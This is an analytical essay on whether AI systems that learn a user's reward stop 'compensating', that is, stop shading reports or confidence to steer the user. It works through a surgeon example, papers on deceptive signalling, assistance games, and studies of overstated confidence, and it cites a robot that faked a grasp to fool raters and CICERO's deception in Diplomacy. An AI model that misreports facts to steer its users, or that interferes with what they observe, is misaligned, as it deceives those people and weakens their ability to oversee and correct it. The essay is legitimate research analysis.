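# Can an AI stop compensating for its user by learning the user's reward?

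## What compensating behaviour is and why a trained AI may learn it

Compensation is behaviour by which an AI system offsets the way its human partner will respond. For example, a diagnostic program that works with a doctor who overtreats may understate how ill a patient is, so that the doctor's overreaction leads to the right treatment. Because people's values differ, one proposal is to let an AI system adapt to each user. In *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, a paper for a NeurIPS workshop on pluralistic alignment, Swaminathan and Danks (2024) warn that when someone outside the human-AI team measures its success, a system that adapts to its user may work around the user, sometimes by deception. They also hold that this behaviour would end if the system's goal became the user's own.

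A reward function gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. The system acts and receives a reward, and the training procedure makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Designers choose the reward but don't write the policy by hand, so the system can learn any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour they didn't have in mind.

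The external goal, G, is the outside measure of success, and the reward function R_G scores it. In a hospital, G might be accurate diagnosis or treatment that fits the patient's condition. The user also has a goal, H, with its own reward function, R_H. G and H may coincide, but often will not.

### A surgeon who operates too often

Suppose an AI reads a patient's scans and reports severity to a surgeon. True severity, s, runs from 0 to 10, and the AI estimates it without error. The AI reports a number, m. The surgeon wants to operate more often than severity warrants, so she treats each patient as two points worse than reported. Her decision, on the same scale, is a = m + b, with b = 2. She believes that m is the AI's true estimate. The team meets G when treatment fits severity, or a = s. A simple reward for this is R_G = −(a − s)², which is zero when a = s and falls as the mismatch grows.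 The surgeon prefers a = s + 2, so her reward is R_H = −(a − s − 2)².

Suppose the AI is trained on R_G and a patient arrives at severity 8. If the AI reports 8, the surgeon decides on 10 and the reward is −4. A report of 7 leads to 9 and a reward of −1, a report of 6 leads to 8 and a reward of 0, and a report of 5 leads to 7 and a reward of −1. If the AI tries these reports often enough during training, it will settle on 6. The same holds for other patients, because putting the surgeon's rule into the reward gives R_G = −(m + b − s)², which peaks at m = s − b. The AI therefore reports patients as two points healthier than its own estimate. The shift, m − s = −2, is the report minus the honest estimate, and it measures the compensation in this example.

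Compensation is a change in a report or action that offsets how a particular user will respond. The change is measured against what the AI would do for a user who shares its goal and responds without error. This comparison is needed because a report can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to compensation, such as a bad scan or a poorly trained model. The AI reports 6 for the patient at 8 because of how this surgeon decides. With a surgeon who decided a = m, the same AI under the same reward would report 8.

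The incentive arises because R_G scores the surgeon's decision, which the AI can affect only through its report. If the designers had instead scored the report by comparing m with s, honesty would have earned the most with any surgeon. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, note that designers do train decision aids to predict accurately, and ask what would happen if the target became the final decision. In a study of antidepressant choice that they cite, clinicians with machine-learning recommendations chose no more accurately than clinicians without them, and both groups did significantly worse than the model alone. Such a result could reasonably tempt designers to train on outcomes.

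The AI must also be able to tell its users apart, or else work with only one. Suppose it serves two surgeons equally often, one with b = 2 and one with b = 0, and cannot distinguish them. Its best single policy is to report s − 1, which loses 1 point of reward per patient with either surgeon, compared with an average loss of 2 under honest reports. This is unfair to the careful surgeon, who gets understated reports because of her colleague. With personalisation, the AI can report s to her and s − 2 to her colleague, which is the exact correction for each.

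### The general argument and its condition

Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *Bias Mitigation via Compensation*, give the argument a general form. Divide the situation that an AI faces into the environment, E, and the behaviour of the other agents, O. Let π* be the policy that earns the most when the others behave optimally, and let x be the action it prescribes. Now suppose that the others behave suboptimally, O′ in place of O, so that x earns less than before. If some other action x′ satisfies

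R(E, O′, x′) > R(E, O′, x),

then π* is no longer the best policy, and σ*, the policy that is best with the actual partners, differs from it. For the surgeon, π* is "report s" and σ* is "report s − 2".

The theorem's condition nearly states its conclusion, since if x′ beats x, then π* is no longer best. The theorem does not establish how often the condition holds, and the condition can fail even when the human errs badly. If a surgeon operates on everyone, choosing a = 10 whatever the report, the AI has no reason to shade its report, because no report earns more than the honest one. The limits of the scale can also restrict compensation. The surgeon in the example chooses 2 for a patient at 0, an error as large as any she makes, but the AI stays honest because it cannot report less than 0. For a patient at 1, it can offset only half of her error.

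Swaminathan and Danks write in their conclusion of "the inevitability of such strategies", but the theorem supports only the claim that an AI that maximises R_G will compensate where it has an action that offsets the partner's error and training finds that action. They also assume that cases are independent, so what the AI does with one patient doesn't affect the next. This rules out a surgeon who learns from earlier cases that the AI is compensating.

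The formalism also treats the behaviour of other agents, including the human, as part of the state, so it is already present when the AI acts. This suits a lane-keeping system that steers against a driver's drift to the left, but not an AI that gives advice, because the human acts after receiving it.

Yet their own worked example is a case of advice. An AI supports a clinician whose coming treatment it expects to be too aggressive, correct or too weak, and it can understate the patient's symptoms, stay out of the matter or exaggerate them. Take the clinician who undertreats. Exaggeration earns +2, because it gets the patient proper treatment, and each of the other actions earns −1. If p is the probability that the AI exaggerates, its expected reward is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. That grows with p, so training drives p toward 1. (They first set the reward for staying out at 0 and then calculate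 with −1. With 0, and the remaining probability split evenly between the other two actions, the expected reward is 2.5p − 0.5, and training pushes the same way.)

The +2 leaves out a step. Exaggeration helps only because this clinician responds to an alarming report by treating more strongly, so the clinician's decision comes after the AI's action and depends on it. A small fix is to put the user's response rule in the state and leave out the user's decision. The response rule is the function that turns a report into a decision, which is a = m + b in the surgeon's case. The rule is in place before the AI acts, and together with the report it determines the decision. The theorem's condition is then whether some other report would bring the user's decision nearer to what G requires.

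Xu and Dean build their model this way from the start; the human's decision is a function of the recommendation and whatever else the human sees. In one example, a loan manager underweights high probabilities of repayment, in effect taking the square root of the odds. If an applicant's true chance of repaying is 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1, but the manager responds as if they were 2 to 1, a chance of 0.67. For him to respond as if they were 4 to 1, the algorithm has to report 16 to 1, a chance of 0.94. In another example, a judge is more lenient toward women than toward men. For a woman and a man who both merit a decision of 0.4, where higher is more favourable, the algorithm recommends 0.27 for her and 0.64 for him.

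The loan manager misreads a number, even if he and his bank agree on everything. So compensation can address either a difference in goals, as with the surgeon, or an error in the response, as with the loan manager, and fixing one may not fix the other.

A user's response rule can also give the report partial weight instead of adding a constant to it. For example, a surgeon who expects a severity of 5 before she reads anything might give the report three quarters of the weight, so that a = 0.75m + 0.25 × 5. An honest report of 8 takes her to 7.25, so the AI must report 9 to get her to 8. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) derives a correction of this kind for an advisor whose client combines advice with prior beliefs by Bayes' rule. The advisor's best recommendation also includes a term that counteracts whatever the client may hear from a personal AI.

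Learning systems do find such policies, at least in simple simulations. Swaminathan and Danks simulated two agents, A and B. A holds a number and sends a signal, B answers with a number, and both receive a reward of +1 if the two numbers add up to 10 and −1 otherwise. Both learn from these rewards. In one condition, B stops learning after the first fifth of the 5,000 rounds, as a crude model of anchoring, the human tendency to cling to early impressions. The agents then succeeded in about 78% of all rounds, against 97% when B kept learning, but the difference was no longer significant in the last 1,000 rounds. A had caught up by sometimes signalling a number other than its own, whereas it signalled its true number when B kept learning.

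This is a small example of the mechanism, though the paper's word for it, "deceive", seems too strong. Signals in this game mean only what the two agents have come to use them for, so a signal that differs from A's number is closer to a private code than to a lie. The two agents also have the same reward throughout, so their goals don't conflict when A offsets B's rigidity.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) provides evidence from experiments with people. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, such as which city a photograph showed or whether a comment was sarcastic. They then saw advice that was right about 80% of the time and could revise their responses, but did so only about half the time. The researchers used several thousand of these observations to train a model of how people use advice. With that model,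 they searched for the distortion of the advice's stated confidence that would most improve people's final answers. Advice worked better when its stated confidence was higher than its accuracy justified, both in simulation and in later experiments with hundreds of participants across four tasks.

It is a mild case. The "AI" was the averaged judgement of earlier participants, and the distortion never changed which answer the advice favoured. Participants earned more for confident correct answers, so their goal matched the system's objective. Even so, Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that the altered advice can mislead the user, and say the method is not currently suitable for practical use.

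### What compensation is not

An AI that reports 8 and adds that surgery looks unwarranted openly disagrees with the surgeon. She still has the true number and can argue back, which she couldn't do if the AI reported 6.

Nudging can also work without misstating any facts. A fitness app that times its notifications to reach a user before dinner is trying to change what he does, but the notifications need not contain anything false. The distinction between nudging and misreporting is less clear when the presentation itself carries information. A confidence marker placed further along a scale than it should be is probably misreporting.

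A system can also correct a decision after the human has made it, as when software moves up job candidates whom a recruiter keeps ranking low. Swaminathan and Danks prefer compensation because it preserves the primacy of the human decision-maker. It does so formally, but when m = s − b is substituted into the surgeon's rule, b cancels and she chooses a = s. Her preference for operating then has no effect on the treatment, as long as the scale leaves room for the shift. Xu and Dean describe the same arrangement as a soft way to implement the algorithm's decision, close to replacing the human with an algorithm. Compensation has the same effect on the patient as an override, but the surgeon would have a chance of noticing an override.

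Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, is easy to confuse with compensation because both shift a report to fit the reader, though in opposite directions. For the patient at 8, a sycophantic AI would give the surgeon who wants to operate a 9 or a 10, while the compensating AI gives her a 6. Testing only whether reports vary with the user won't distinguish the two, but checking the direction of the shift will if the user's leanings are known.

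### A borrowed name and two awkward illustrations

The term "social compensation" comes from social psychology, where it concerns how much effort people make in groups. People often make less effort when they work together, which psychologists call social loafing. Williams and Karau (1991), in *Social loafing and social compensation: The effects of expectations of co-worker performance*, tested the hypothesis that people will instead work harder together than alone if the task matters to them and they expect their co-workers to do badly at it. In one experiment, a confederate of the experimenter let slip that he was, or was not, going to make an effort, and participants then listed uses for a pair of scissors. Participants made up for his lack of effort when he had said he wasn't going to try.

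Later work has supported the effect. One worry was that it came from the choice of control group, whose members worked side by side and could compare their performance. *Social Compensation* (2006) reports a direct test that contradicted this explanation and suggested that such control groups had, if anything, made the effect look smaller than it is.

The analogy with AI holds for the trigger, since both the people and the AI expect a partner to fall short and have a stake in the joint result, but their methods differ. The people with the scissors wrote more slips of paper and told nobody anything false, whereas the AI in the surgeon example makes no extra effort and changes what the surgeon believes. Swaminathan and Danks extend the term in another way when they describe an AI that bases its decisions on its partner's deficiencies and "not on predefined goals". The surgeon's AI does have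 a predefined goal, R_G, which stays the same with every surgeon while the best report changes.

Two real systems have been offered as examples of compensating behaviour, but neither clearly fits. One is a simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the first-hand account, reports that the robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its manipulator between the object and the camera, so that it looked like a grasp to the people judging the video. The researchers addressed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The robot did exploit a human weakness, the difficulty of seeing depth on a flat screen. But compensation offsets a weakness so that the result comes closer to the external goal, and this robot earned approval without grasping anything.

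The robot that faked the grasp was already learning its reward from people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues behind the announcement, describes the method, although the hand does not appear in its main text. A person watches two clips of a second or two and picks the better one. A neural network fits a reward function to many such choices, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on that estimate. Because the robot had no fixed external reward to serve at its user's expense, the episode is better evidence about the limits of learned rewards than about compensation.

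The other illustration is CICERO, an AI that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then decide whether to honour them. Its developers called it "largely honest", but Swaminathan and Danks cite a later analysis of its games that found premeditated deception, broken deals and an invented excuse for technical downtime. None of the incidents they describe is compensation, because allies in Diplomacy are also rivals, and CICERO and the players it misled had no shared measure of success that those players' mistakes could have put at risk. CICERO would have been compensating if it had given a clumsy ally a false report to steer him into a move that was good for both of them.

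## Would an AI with the user's true reward still compensate?

An AI that has learned its user's true reward may still compensate for her if she is bad at getting what she wants. The surgeon's AI reports 6 for a patient whose severity is 8 because its reward compares treatment with severity, while she wants to treat two points above severity. Retraining the AI on her own reward, R_H, would seem to remove the reason for this shift, and Swaminathan and Danks conclude that such an AI would have no need to compensate for her. They doubt that real reward learning can get that far, but they take their conclusion about the ideal case for granted.

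### The elimination argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Shading a report pays only if it leads the user to a decision that the AI's reward scores higher than the one she would make after an honest report.
2. After adaptation, the AI's reward is R_H.
3. After an honest report, the user makes the decision that R_H scores highest.

If all three hold, no shaded report can score higher than the honest one. This reasoning is valid, and it applies to the surgeon as described so far. An honest report of 8 leads her to decide on 10, which scores 0 under R_H = −(a − s − 2)², the best possible score. The old report of 6 leads her to decide on 8, which scores −4. An AI that tries both reports often enough will go back from reporting 6 to reporting 8.

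The conclusion is slightly weaker than it sounds, because other reports can earn as much reward as the honest one. Suppose the surgeon decides only whether to operate, and does so when m + 2 reaches 7. After honest reports she operates on every patient at 5 or above, as she wishes. An AI trained on R_G subtracts 2 from each report, so she operates only on patients at 7 or above. If the designers retrain this AI on R_H, subtracting 2 loses it reward only for patients between 5 and 7. For a patient at 8, reports of 6 and 8 both lead to an operation and earn the same reward, so the AI gains nothing by reporting honestly. A system that learns one rule for all patients would probably still stop subtracting 2 for all of them.

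The premise that the user acts optimally does most of the work, and Swaminathan and Danks adopt it in only one of their two models. In a signalling game, where an informed sender chooses a message and a receiver acts on it, they assume that the human acts optimally by her own utility. They then argue that the AI has an incentive to send inaccurate signals wherever its utility and hers favour different actions. That gets from a difference in goals to shading. The elimination argument needs the converse, that without a difference in goals there is no shading, and the game doesn't establish it. (Their numerical example of the game can't help, because its solution has the user choosing one response with probability 59/37, which is more than 1.)

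Their main theorem, by contrast, is about partners who act suboptimally, whether or not the partner's goal differs from the AI's. They also introduce compensation as an adjustment to a person's "stable biases—cognitive, emotional, societal". A cognitive bias is a fault in how someone reasons, so changing the AI's reward does not fix it. The elimination argument therefore covers only some of the behaviour they set out to explain.

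### Partial adaptation

Designers may not want to give up the external goal entirely. Even Swaminathan and Danks, when they discuss a system that adapts to a doctor who over-prescribes surgery, would keep fixed restrictions in place, such as a ban on recommendations that violate medical guidelines. A simple way to represent a compromise is to blend the two rewards:

R = (1 − λ)R_G + λR_H,

where λ runs from 0, for no adaptation, to 1, for complete adaptation. Let x = a − s be the amount by which treatment exceeds severity. Then

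R = −(1 − λ)x² − λ(x − b)² = −(x − λb)² − λ(1 − λ)b².

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the AI earns the most when x = λb. The surgeon chooses a = m + b, which means that the AI has to report m = s + λb − b. The shift is therefore

m − s = −(1 − λ)b.

With b = 2 and a patient at 8, the AI reports 6 when λ = 0, 7 when λ = 0.5, 7.8 when λ = 0.9 and 8 when λ = 1. The shift shrinks in proportion as the AI's reward moves toward the surgeon's, and it disappears only when the two rewards match.

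But that proportionality comes from the squared penalties. If the penalties were linear in the distance missed, with R_G = −|a − s| and R_H = −|a − s − b|, the AI would aim entirely at whichever goal had more weight. Its shift would stay at −2 for every λ below one half and be zero for every λ above it. Squaring makes the penalty for a large miss disproportionately larger than for a small one, so even a little weight on G moves the AI toward a compromise.

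### A user who misses her own target

These calculations assume that the surgeon gives the AI's number full weight and adds exactly what she wants to add, but real experts are less reliable. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) describes them as idiosyncratic and imperfect advice-takers, who may reject accurate recommendations and accept wrong ones. Their response depends on their own confidence, which may be misplaced, and on the AI's stated confidence.

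Suppose, then, that the surgeon gives the report a weight of w and gives the remaining weight to μ0, the severity she expected before reading it. She still adds her 2 points, so her response rule is

a = wm + (1 − w)μ0 + b.

Let b̂ be the AI's estimate of how far above severity she wants to treat. The AI therefore aims at a = s + b̂. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the report gives

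m − s = (b̂ − b)/w + ((1 − w)/w)(s − μ0).

The first part of the shift comes from a difference in goals, and it vanishes when the AI has learned her reward exactly (b̂ = b). The second part corrects for her tendency to stay close to her prior expectation. It contains neither b nor b̂, so learning her reward does not change it.

With w = 0.75, μ0 = 5 and a patient at 8, an honest report leads the surgeon to 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 5 + 2 = 9.25, although she wants 10. An AI with her exact reward has b̂ = b, and the formula still gives a shift of (0.25/0.75) × 3 = 1. The AI therefore reports 9 instead of the honest 8, and she decides on 10.

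Adaptation can make a report less accurate. For patients above μ0, the two parts of the shift have opposite signs before adaptation and partly cancel. If w falls to 0.6, an AI trained on R_G, for which b̂ = 0, reports about 6.7 for the patient at 8, which is 1.3 points too low. After it learns the surgeon's reward, it reports 10, which is 2 points too high. For patients below μ0, the two parts have the same sign, so learning her reward brings the report closer to the truth.

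A weight below 1 is a mistake only if the report is reliable enough to justify more. The AI in the example measures severity exactly, so relying on her prior expectation can only make the surgeon less accurate. If the scan were noisy, she would be right to rely partly on what is typical, and an AI with her reward would have nothing to correct. But it may have something to correct if they both adjust for the noise. Suppose a noisy scan reads 9, and the AI lowers its estimate to 8 because most patients are near 5. The surgeon doesn't know about this adjustment and makes it again, which takes her to 7.25 before she adds her 2 points. To get her back to 8, the AI has to report 9, the original reading. That 9 is misleading if the screen labels it as the AI's estimate rather than the scan reading.

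Liu and Sinchaisri derive the same correction in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. Their advisor wants to bring a client's decision to a target r, which may simply be the truth. The client's own estimate starts at μ0, and r_A measures how precise she thinks the advice is relative to that starting point. If she has no other source, the advisor's best recommendation is

r + (1/r_A)(r − μ0).

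The client's weight on the advice, w, is r_A/(1 + r_A), so (1 − w)/w equals 1/r_A. If the client expects 5 and the advisor aims at 8, a weight of 0.75 again gives a recommendation of 9. In this model the correction fully offsets the client's starting expectation, so the advisor's remaining loss doesn't depend on it. Thus, even when the advisor and client both want only the truth, the advisor does best by recommending something other than the truth.

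A second source of advice gives the advisor another reason to depart from the truth. If the client also always consults a personal AI that recommends 6 and has a third of the advisor's influence, the advisor's best recommendation rises from 9 to about 9.7. If she consults it only sometimes, no single recommendation is right both when she does and when she doesn't, so some error remains even though the advisor and client agree about the goal.

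### Shared rewards in simulations and formal models

A learning system can find such a correction without anyone deriving it. In the number game that Swaminathan and Danks simulated, the sender found one when its partner responded badly and had stopped learning, even though both agents had the same reward.

But the signals in that game had meaning only between the sender and the receiver. If the receiver stops learning while it still answers a signal of 6 with a 3, a sender that holds a 7 does well to signal 6, and "6" comes to mean 7. A surgeon's severity scale, by contrast, has a meaning she learned elsewhere, so reporting a 9 for a patient at 8 gives her a false belief.

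Researchers have proved a related result for assistance games, models in which an AI seeks to maximise the human's payoff and so has the user's true reward by construction. In the game studied in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI chooses whether to leave a human the chance to switch it off. Even though the AI shares the human's payoff, it has no incentive to defer when it already knows everything the human knows.

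*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) proves that the best assistant of this kind must sometimes interfere with what the user observes, even when she plays optimally and the assistant has otherwise equivalent actions that leave her observations alone. This can happen even if all the stated premises of the elimination argument hold, because the argument also depends on the unstated assumption that an honest report gives the user everything she needs. That assumption may be false when each side sees only part of the situation.

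In the surgeon's case, a form with too little room is enough to cause the problem. Suppose the AI knows that a patient with a severity of 8 is frail, which the surgeon would count as a reason to treat one point less aggressively, but the form has room only for severity. If she puts full weight on the report and adds her usual 2 points, an AI with her exact reward would report 7, so that she decides on 9, the treatment she would have chosen with full knowledge. The 7 is a false severity score, but it isn't compensation, because the surgeon made no error and the AI would send the same number to a user who never makes errors. If the form had a line for comments, the AI could report the frailty there and would have no incentive to change the score.

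*Observation Interference* finds another incentive for the assistant to interfere with the human's observations. If she considers only the immediate outcomes of her decisions, the assistant may interfere to learn what she prefers. This incentive disappears if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant her preferences.

The paper's result about irrational users is closer to compensation. It shows that an assistant can have a reason to interfere when the user follows the Boltzmann model, choosing better options more often than worse ones but not always. Suppose two operations are worth 2 and 1 to the surgeon, and she picks each with probability proportional to e raised to its apparent worth. She picks the better one 73% of the time. If the AI tells her that the better one is worth 4, she picks it 95% of the time, and the average worth of her choices, by her own measure, rises from 1.73 to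 1.95. If she always picked the better operation, the exaggeration would not improve her choices.

### Evidence from people

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an experiment, the City Manager Game, which 69 people completed online as part of a university course. Participants acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They then saw one or two recommendations and gave a final forecast. The recommendations were labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI or a human expert, but the researchers had set all the numbers in advance. More accurate forecasts earned a higher score, so participants shared the goal of an advisor who wants them to be right.

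When the city's AI was the only source, the rule that best fitted participants' final forecasts put a weight w of 0.65 on the advice and 0.35 on their own first forecast. The correction factor (1 − w)/w is then about 0.54, so a participant whose first forecast was 70 too low would have needed advice about 38 too high to end up at the right number.

Instead of that correction, the researchers tested whether the city's AI could offset the personal AI's errors. In some rounds, they placed the city AI's recommendation as far from the true outcome as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side, so that anyone who averaged the two would be exactly right. The average final error was 24.9 in these rounds and 30.3 with unadjusted advice. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5, so the adjustment may have had no effect. It also required knowing the true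 outcome, which a real advisor wouldn't know.

The weights help explain why so much error remained. In earlier rounds with both AIs on screen, participants put 0.35 of the weight on their own first forecasts, 0.37 on the city's AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. Averaging the two recommendations cancels the personal AI's error but leaves the participant's own error unchanged.

Vodrahalli and colleagues' test of overstated confidence is better evidence that a distortion can help people reach their own goal. They recruited 50 Americans for each of four tasks and randomly gave each person advice with either the original or the overstated confidence. Overstating the confidence helped on nearly all of the tasks. The gains were larger for paintings and city photographs, where the advice was right about 90% and 87% of the time, than for sarcasm and income, where it was right 78% of the time.

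They then tested the same alteration, without refitting it, on new participants in the United Kingdom, 50 for each of two tasks. Final accuracy with altered advice was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings, 1.7 points higher for city photographs and 5.2 points higher overall. The improvement was statistically significant in the combined American and British data (p = 0.009).

A simple model in the same paper shows why overstatement can work. For example, someone might follow advice only if its stated confidence is at least 10 points above her own. She is 70% sure of an answer, though people in her position are right only 60% of the time. If an AI is 75% sure and says so, she ignores it. If it claims 81%, she follows it and is right more often. The AI would have no reason to exaggerate if she judged her own accuracy correctly and followed whichever source was more likely to be right.

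It is less clear whether the careful fitting mattered. In a further test with 100 people and the painting task, one group received advice that always showed the same high confidence, so it gave no information about which answers were doubtful. After adjustment for participants' first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points in this group, 28.5 with the fitted distortion and 19.0 with the original advice. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the small gap between the first two figures means little. Still, much of the benefit may have come from just making good advice more forceful.

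Overstated confidence can also do harm. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify the city in a photograph with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Its advice improved people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence matched its accuracy, but by only 7.2 points when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident. People with the overconfident AI took more wrong advice, and only 26% noticed the overconfidence.

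In a second experiment, also with 126 people, the researchers told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on each answer. About three quarters then recognised it, but they lost trust in the AI's predictions and rejected more of its good advice. The team's results did not improve significantly.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Vodrahalli and colleagues studied people who underused advice that was usually better than their own judgment, and chose the distortion to counter that. Li and colleagues raised or lowered confidence by a fixed amount, whatever the participants' tendencies were. An AI with the user's reward would have no reason to use a fixed adjustment. It would overstate its confidence to people who discount good advice and understate it to people who rely on advice too much, and it could do harm if it mistook one kind of person for the other. Neither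 team tested experts at work, so a surgeon might respond differently from the participants in either study.

An AI can compensate for a user's errors without stating a false number. Wolczynski and colleagues propose an advisor that learns each expert's strengths, confidence and way of accepting advice. It specialises in cases where that expert needs help and can be persuaded, and it stays silent where advice would probably do more harm than good. The confidence it states is its estimate of the chance that the advice is right. In tests that combined real data with simulated human behaviour, such advisors added more value than the alternatives across a range of experts. The advisor is compensating when it stays silent because the expert would wrongly reject its advice. But the design also counts the time an expert spends resolving a disagreement, and silence to save that time would make sense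 even with a faultless user.

### A wish or a mistake

The calculations so far assume that the surgeon wants the extra 2 points. She may instead believe, wrongly, that patients turn out 2 points worse than their scans suggest. In that case she wants treatment to match severity but overshoots because she misjudges severity, and her true reward is −(a − s)², the same as R_G.

Retraining the AI on her true reward then changes nothing, because her goal was always the same as the hospital's. The AI aims at a = s, she still adds 2, and it still reports 6 for a patient at 8.

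The 2 points can also be a mixture. Let b = v + k, where v is what she wishes to add and k is what she adds by mistake. An AI with her exact reward aims at s + v. If she takes the report at full weight, its shift is −k, the whole of the mistake and none of the wish. For a patient at 8, the possibilities look like this:

| The surgeon's extra 2 points | Treatment she really wants | Report from an AI with her true reward | Her own score after an honest report of 8 |
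|---|---|---|---|
| All wish (v = 2, k = 0) | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Half and half (v = 1, k = 1) | 9 | 7 | −1 |
| All mistake (v = 0, k = 2) | 8 | 6 | −4 |

All three surgeons respond to every report the same way, so someone who watches only their decisions can't tell them apart, and there are proofs that this difficulty is general. An AI that learns from those decisions might easily treat the whole 2 points as something the surgeon wants and report an honest 8 to everyone. It would then stop compensating for the mistaken surgeon because it had learned her reward wrongly, whereas an AI that understood her would have kept reporting 6. She would get truthful reports and overtreat her patients, which is the worst result in the table by her own standard.

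Her true reward might also include a wish to hear the truth. Liu and Sinchaisri analyse an advisor who is penalised for departing from a reference recommendation, and their result carries over if the reference is the honest report. Suppose the mistaken surgeon's reward is −(a − s)² − κ(m − s)², where κ measures how much she minds a false report. The AI's best shift is then −2/(1 + κ). If she cares about honest reports as much as about correct treatment (κ = 1), the AI reports 7 and she decides on 9. The shift shrinks as κ grows but is never zero for finite κ.

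The AI could also try to correct the mistake openly. It could report 8, show her that patients like this one do no worse than their scans suggest, and leave the decision to her. If this persuades her, she stops adding the 2 points and decides on 8. A reward that depends only on her decision is 0 here, the same as when she decides on 8 after a false report of 6. But persuasion can fail, whereas the false report works as long as she takes it at face value, so an AI trained on that reward would tend to prefer the false report.

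## Why the user's reward is learned only approximately

To serve the surgeon's own reward, an AI must first infer it, and she may never have put a number on how far above severity she wants to treat. Swaminathan and Danks write that inference to a person's goals is "almost always partial and noisy", so they expect adaptation to reduce compensation but not end it. They give this claim only one sentence, but research on reward learning mostly supports it. That research also shows that more data will remove only some of the errors.

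### How a system infers a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's decisions and looks for a reward that would make them good ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy. If the AI reports 8 and the surgeon decides on 10, the difference a − m is 2, and the average difference over many patients is a natural estimate, b̂, of how much she wants to add. The AI can also learn this from her corrections. If it proposes a treatment level of 9 for a patient at 8 and she changes it to 10, her choice is again 2 above the patient's level.

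Comparisons take one more step. Suppose the AI shows her two plans for a patient, 1 point and 2 points above severity. By her reward they score −(1 − b)² and −(2 − b)², so the more aggressive plan is ahead by 2b − 3. Under the Boltzmann model, she picks it with probability

1/(1 + e^−(2b − 3)),

which is 73% when b = 2. The AI works backwards. If she picks the more aggressive plan in 73% of many such choices, it concludes that b = 2. The reward models behind chat assistants commonly use the same formula, with a neural network in place of the single number b. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a version that keeps refitting the reward while the system acts, so people keep judging behaviour that earlier estimates have shaped.

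*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the inference as an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share the human's reward but only the human knows its parameter, θ. For the surgeon, θ would be b. The robot starts with a range of possible values and narrows it by watching what she does. A robot that learns that someone wants coffee should fetch it for them rather than want coffee itself. Swaminathan and Danks cite two ways for an AI to move from R_G to R_H: this game and active preference-based learning, in which the system chooses which comparisons to ask for.

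The game gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, she first makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52 and she considers only her own two items, she makes two paperclips. A robot that treats this as ordinary expert behaviour learns only that θ is above 0.5. If it considers all such values equally likely, its best guess is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.04 on her own items, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, which are worth 50.

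Users who want to be understood may therefore act differently than they would alone, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tell designers to expect this. A surgeon who wants the AI to learn quickly might exaggerate her leaning in her decisions for a few weeks. An AI that mistook those decisions for her normal practice would overestimate b.

The solution also assumes that the two players can coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) shows how to solve larger versions of the game and relax the assumption that the human is rational, but it still assumes that she knows her own reward.

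### Noise, averaging, drift and a wrong model

Suppose the surgeon's true b is 2, and the AI uses the differences a − m to form an estimate, b̂. The remaining gap is e = b − b̂.

The simplest source of error is noise. If her decisions vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of n differences is typically off by 1/√n points. That is 0.2 after 25 patients, 0.1 after 100 and 0.05 after 400. Halving the error takes four times as many patients, but with enough patients the error can be made as small as desired. The estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

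With few decisions from any one surgeon, a system usually does better if it starts from what other surgeons want. Suppose the average surgeon adds nothing, and the AI gives that average as much weight as 10 patients. After 30 patients,

b̂ = (30 × 2 + 10 × 0)/40 = 1.5.

Swaminathan and Danks remark that an AI might learn a reward "smoother" than R_H, which could mean that the estimate flattens whatever is unusual about the person. The estimate improves slowly with more patients, reaching 1.8 after 90. Unlike noise, this error has a predictable direction, since the estimate is too low for surgeons who like to operate more than average and too high for those who like it less. A weight of 10 patients is right if a single surgeon's decisions vary about three times as much as surgeons' wishes differ from one another. If surgeons differ more than that, the weight is too heavy, and the extra error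 falls mostly on those with unusual wishes.

People also change. In a footnote, Swaminathan and Danks concede that personalisation assumes stable and precise values, while real values vary with time and context. Suppose b rises by 0.01 with each patient, and the AI moves its estimate each time by 5% of the difference between what it observed and what it expected. The estimate falls behind b until the gap reaches 0.2, where the 5% correction equals the 0.01 rise. The gap then stays at 0.2 however long the AI and the user work together.

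A learning rate of 20% would cut the lag to 0.05. But the estimate would then depend heavily on the last few patients, and the noise in her decisions would typically cause an error of 0.33, up from 0.16. No constant rate brings the overall error below about 0.24. An AI that knew the drift was steady could correct for the lag by extrapolating, but people rarely change that steadily.

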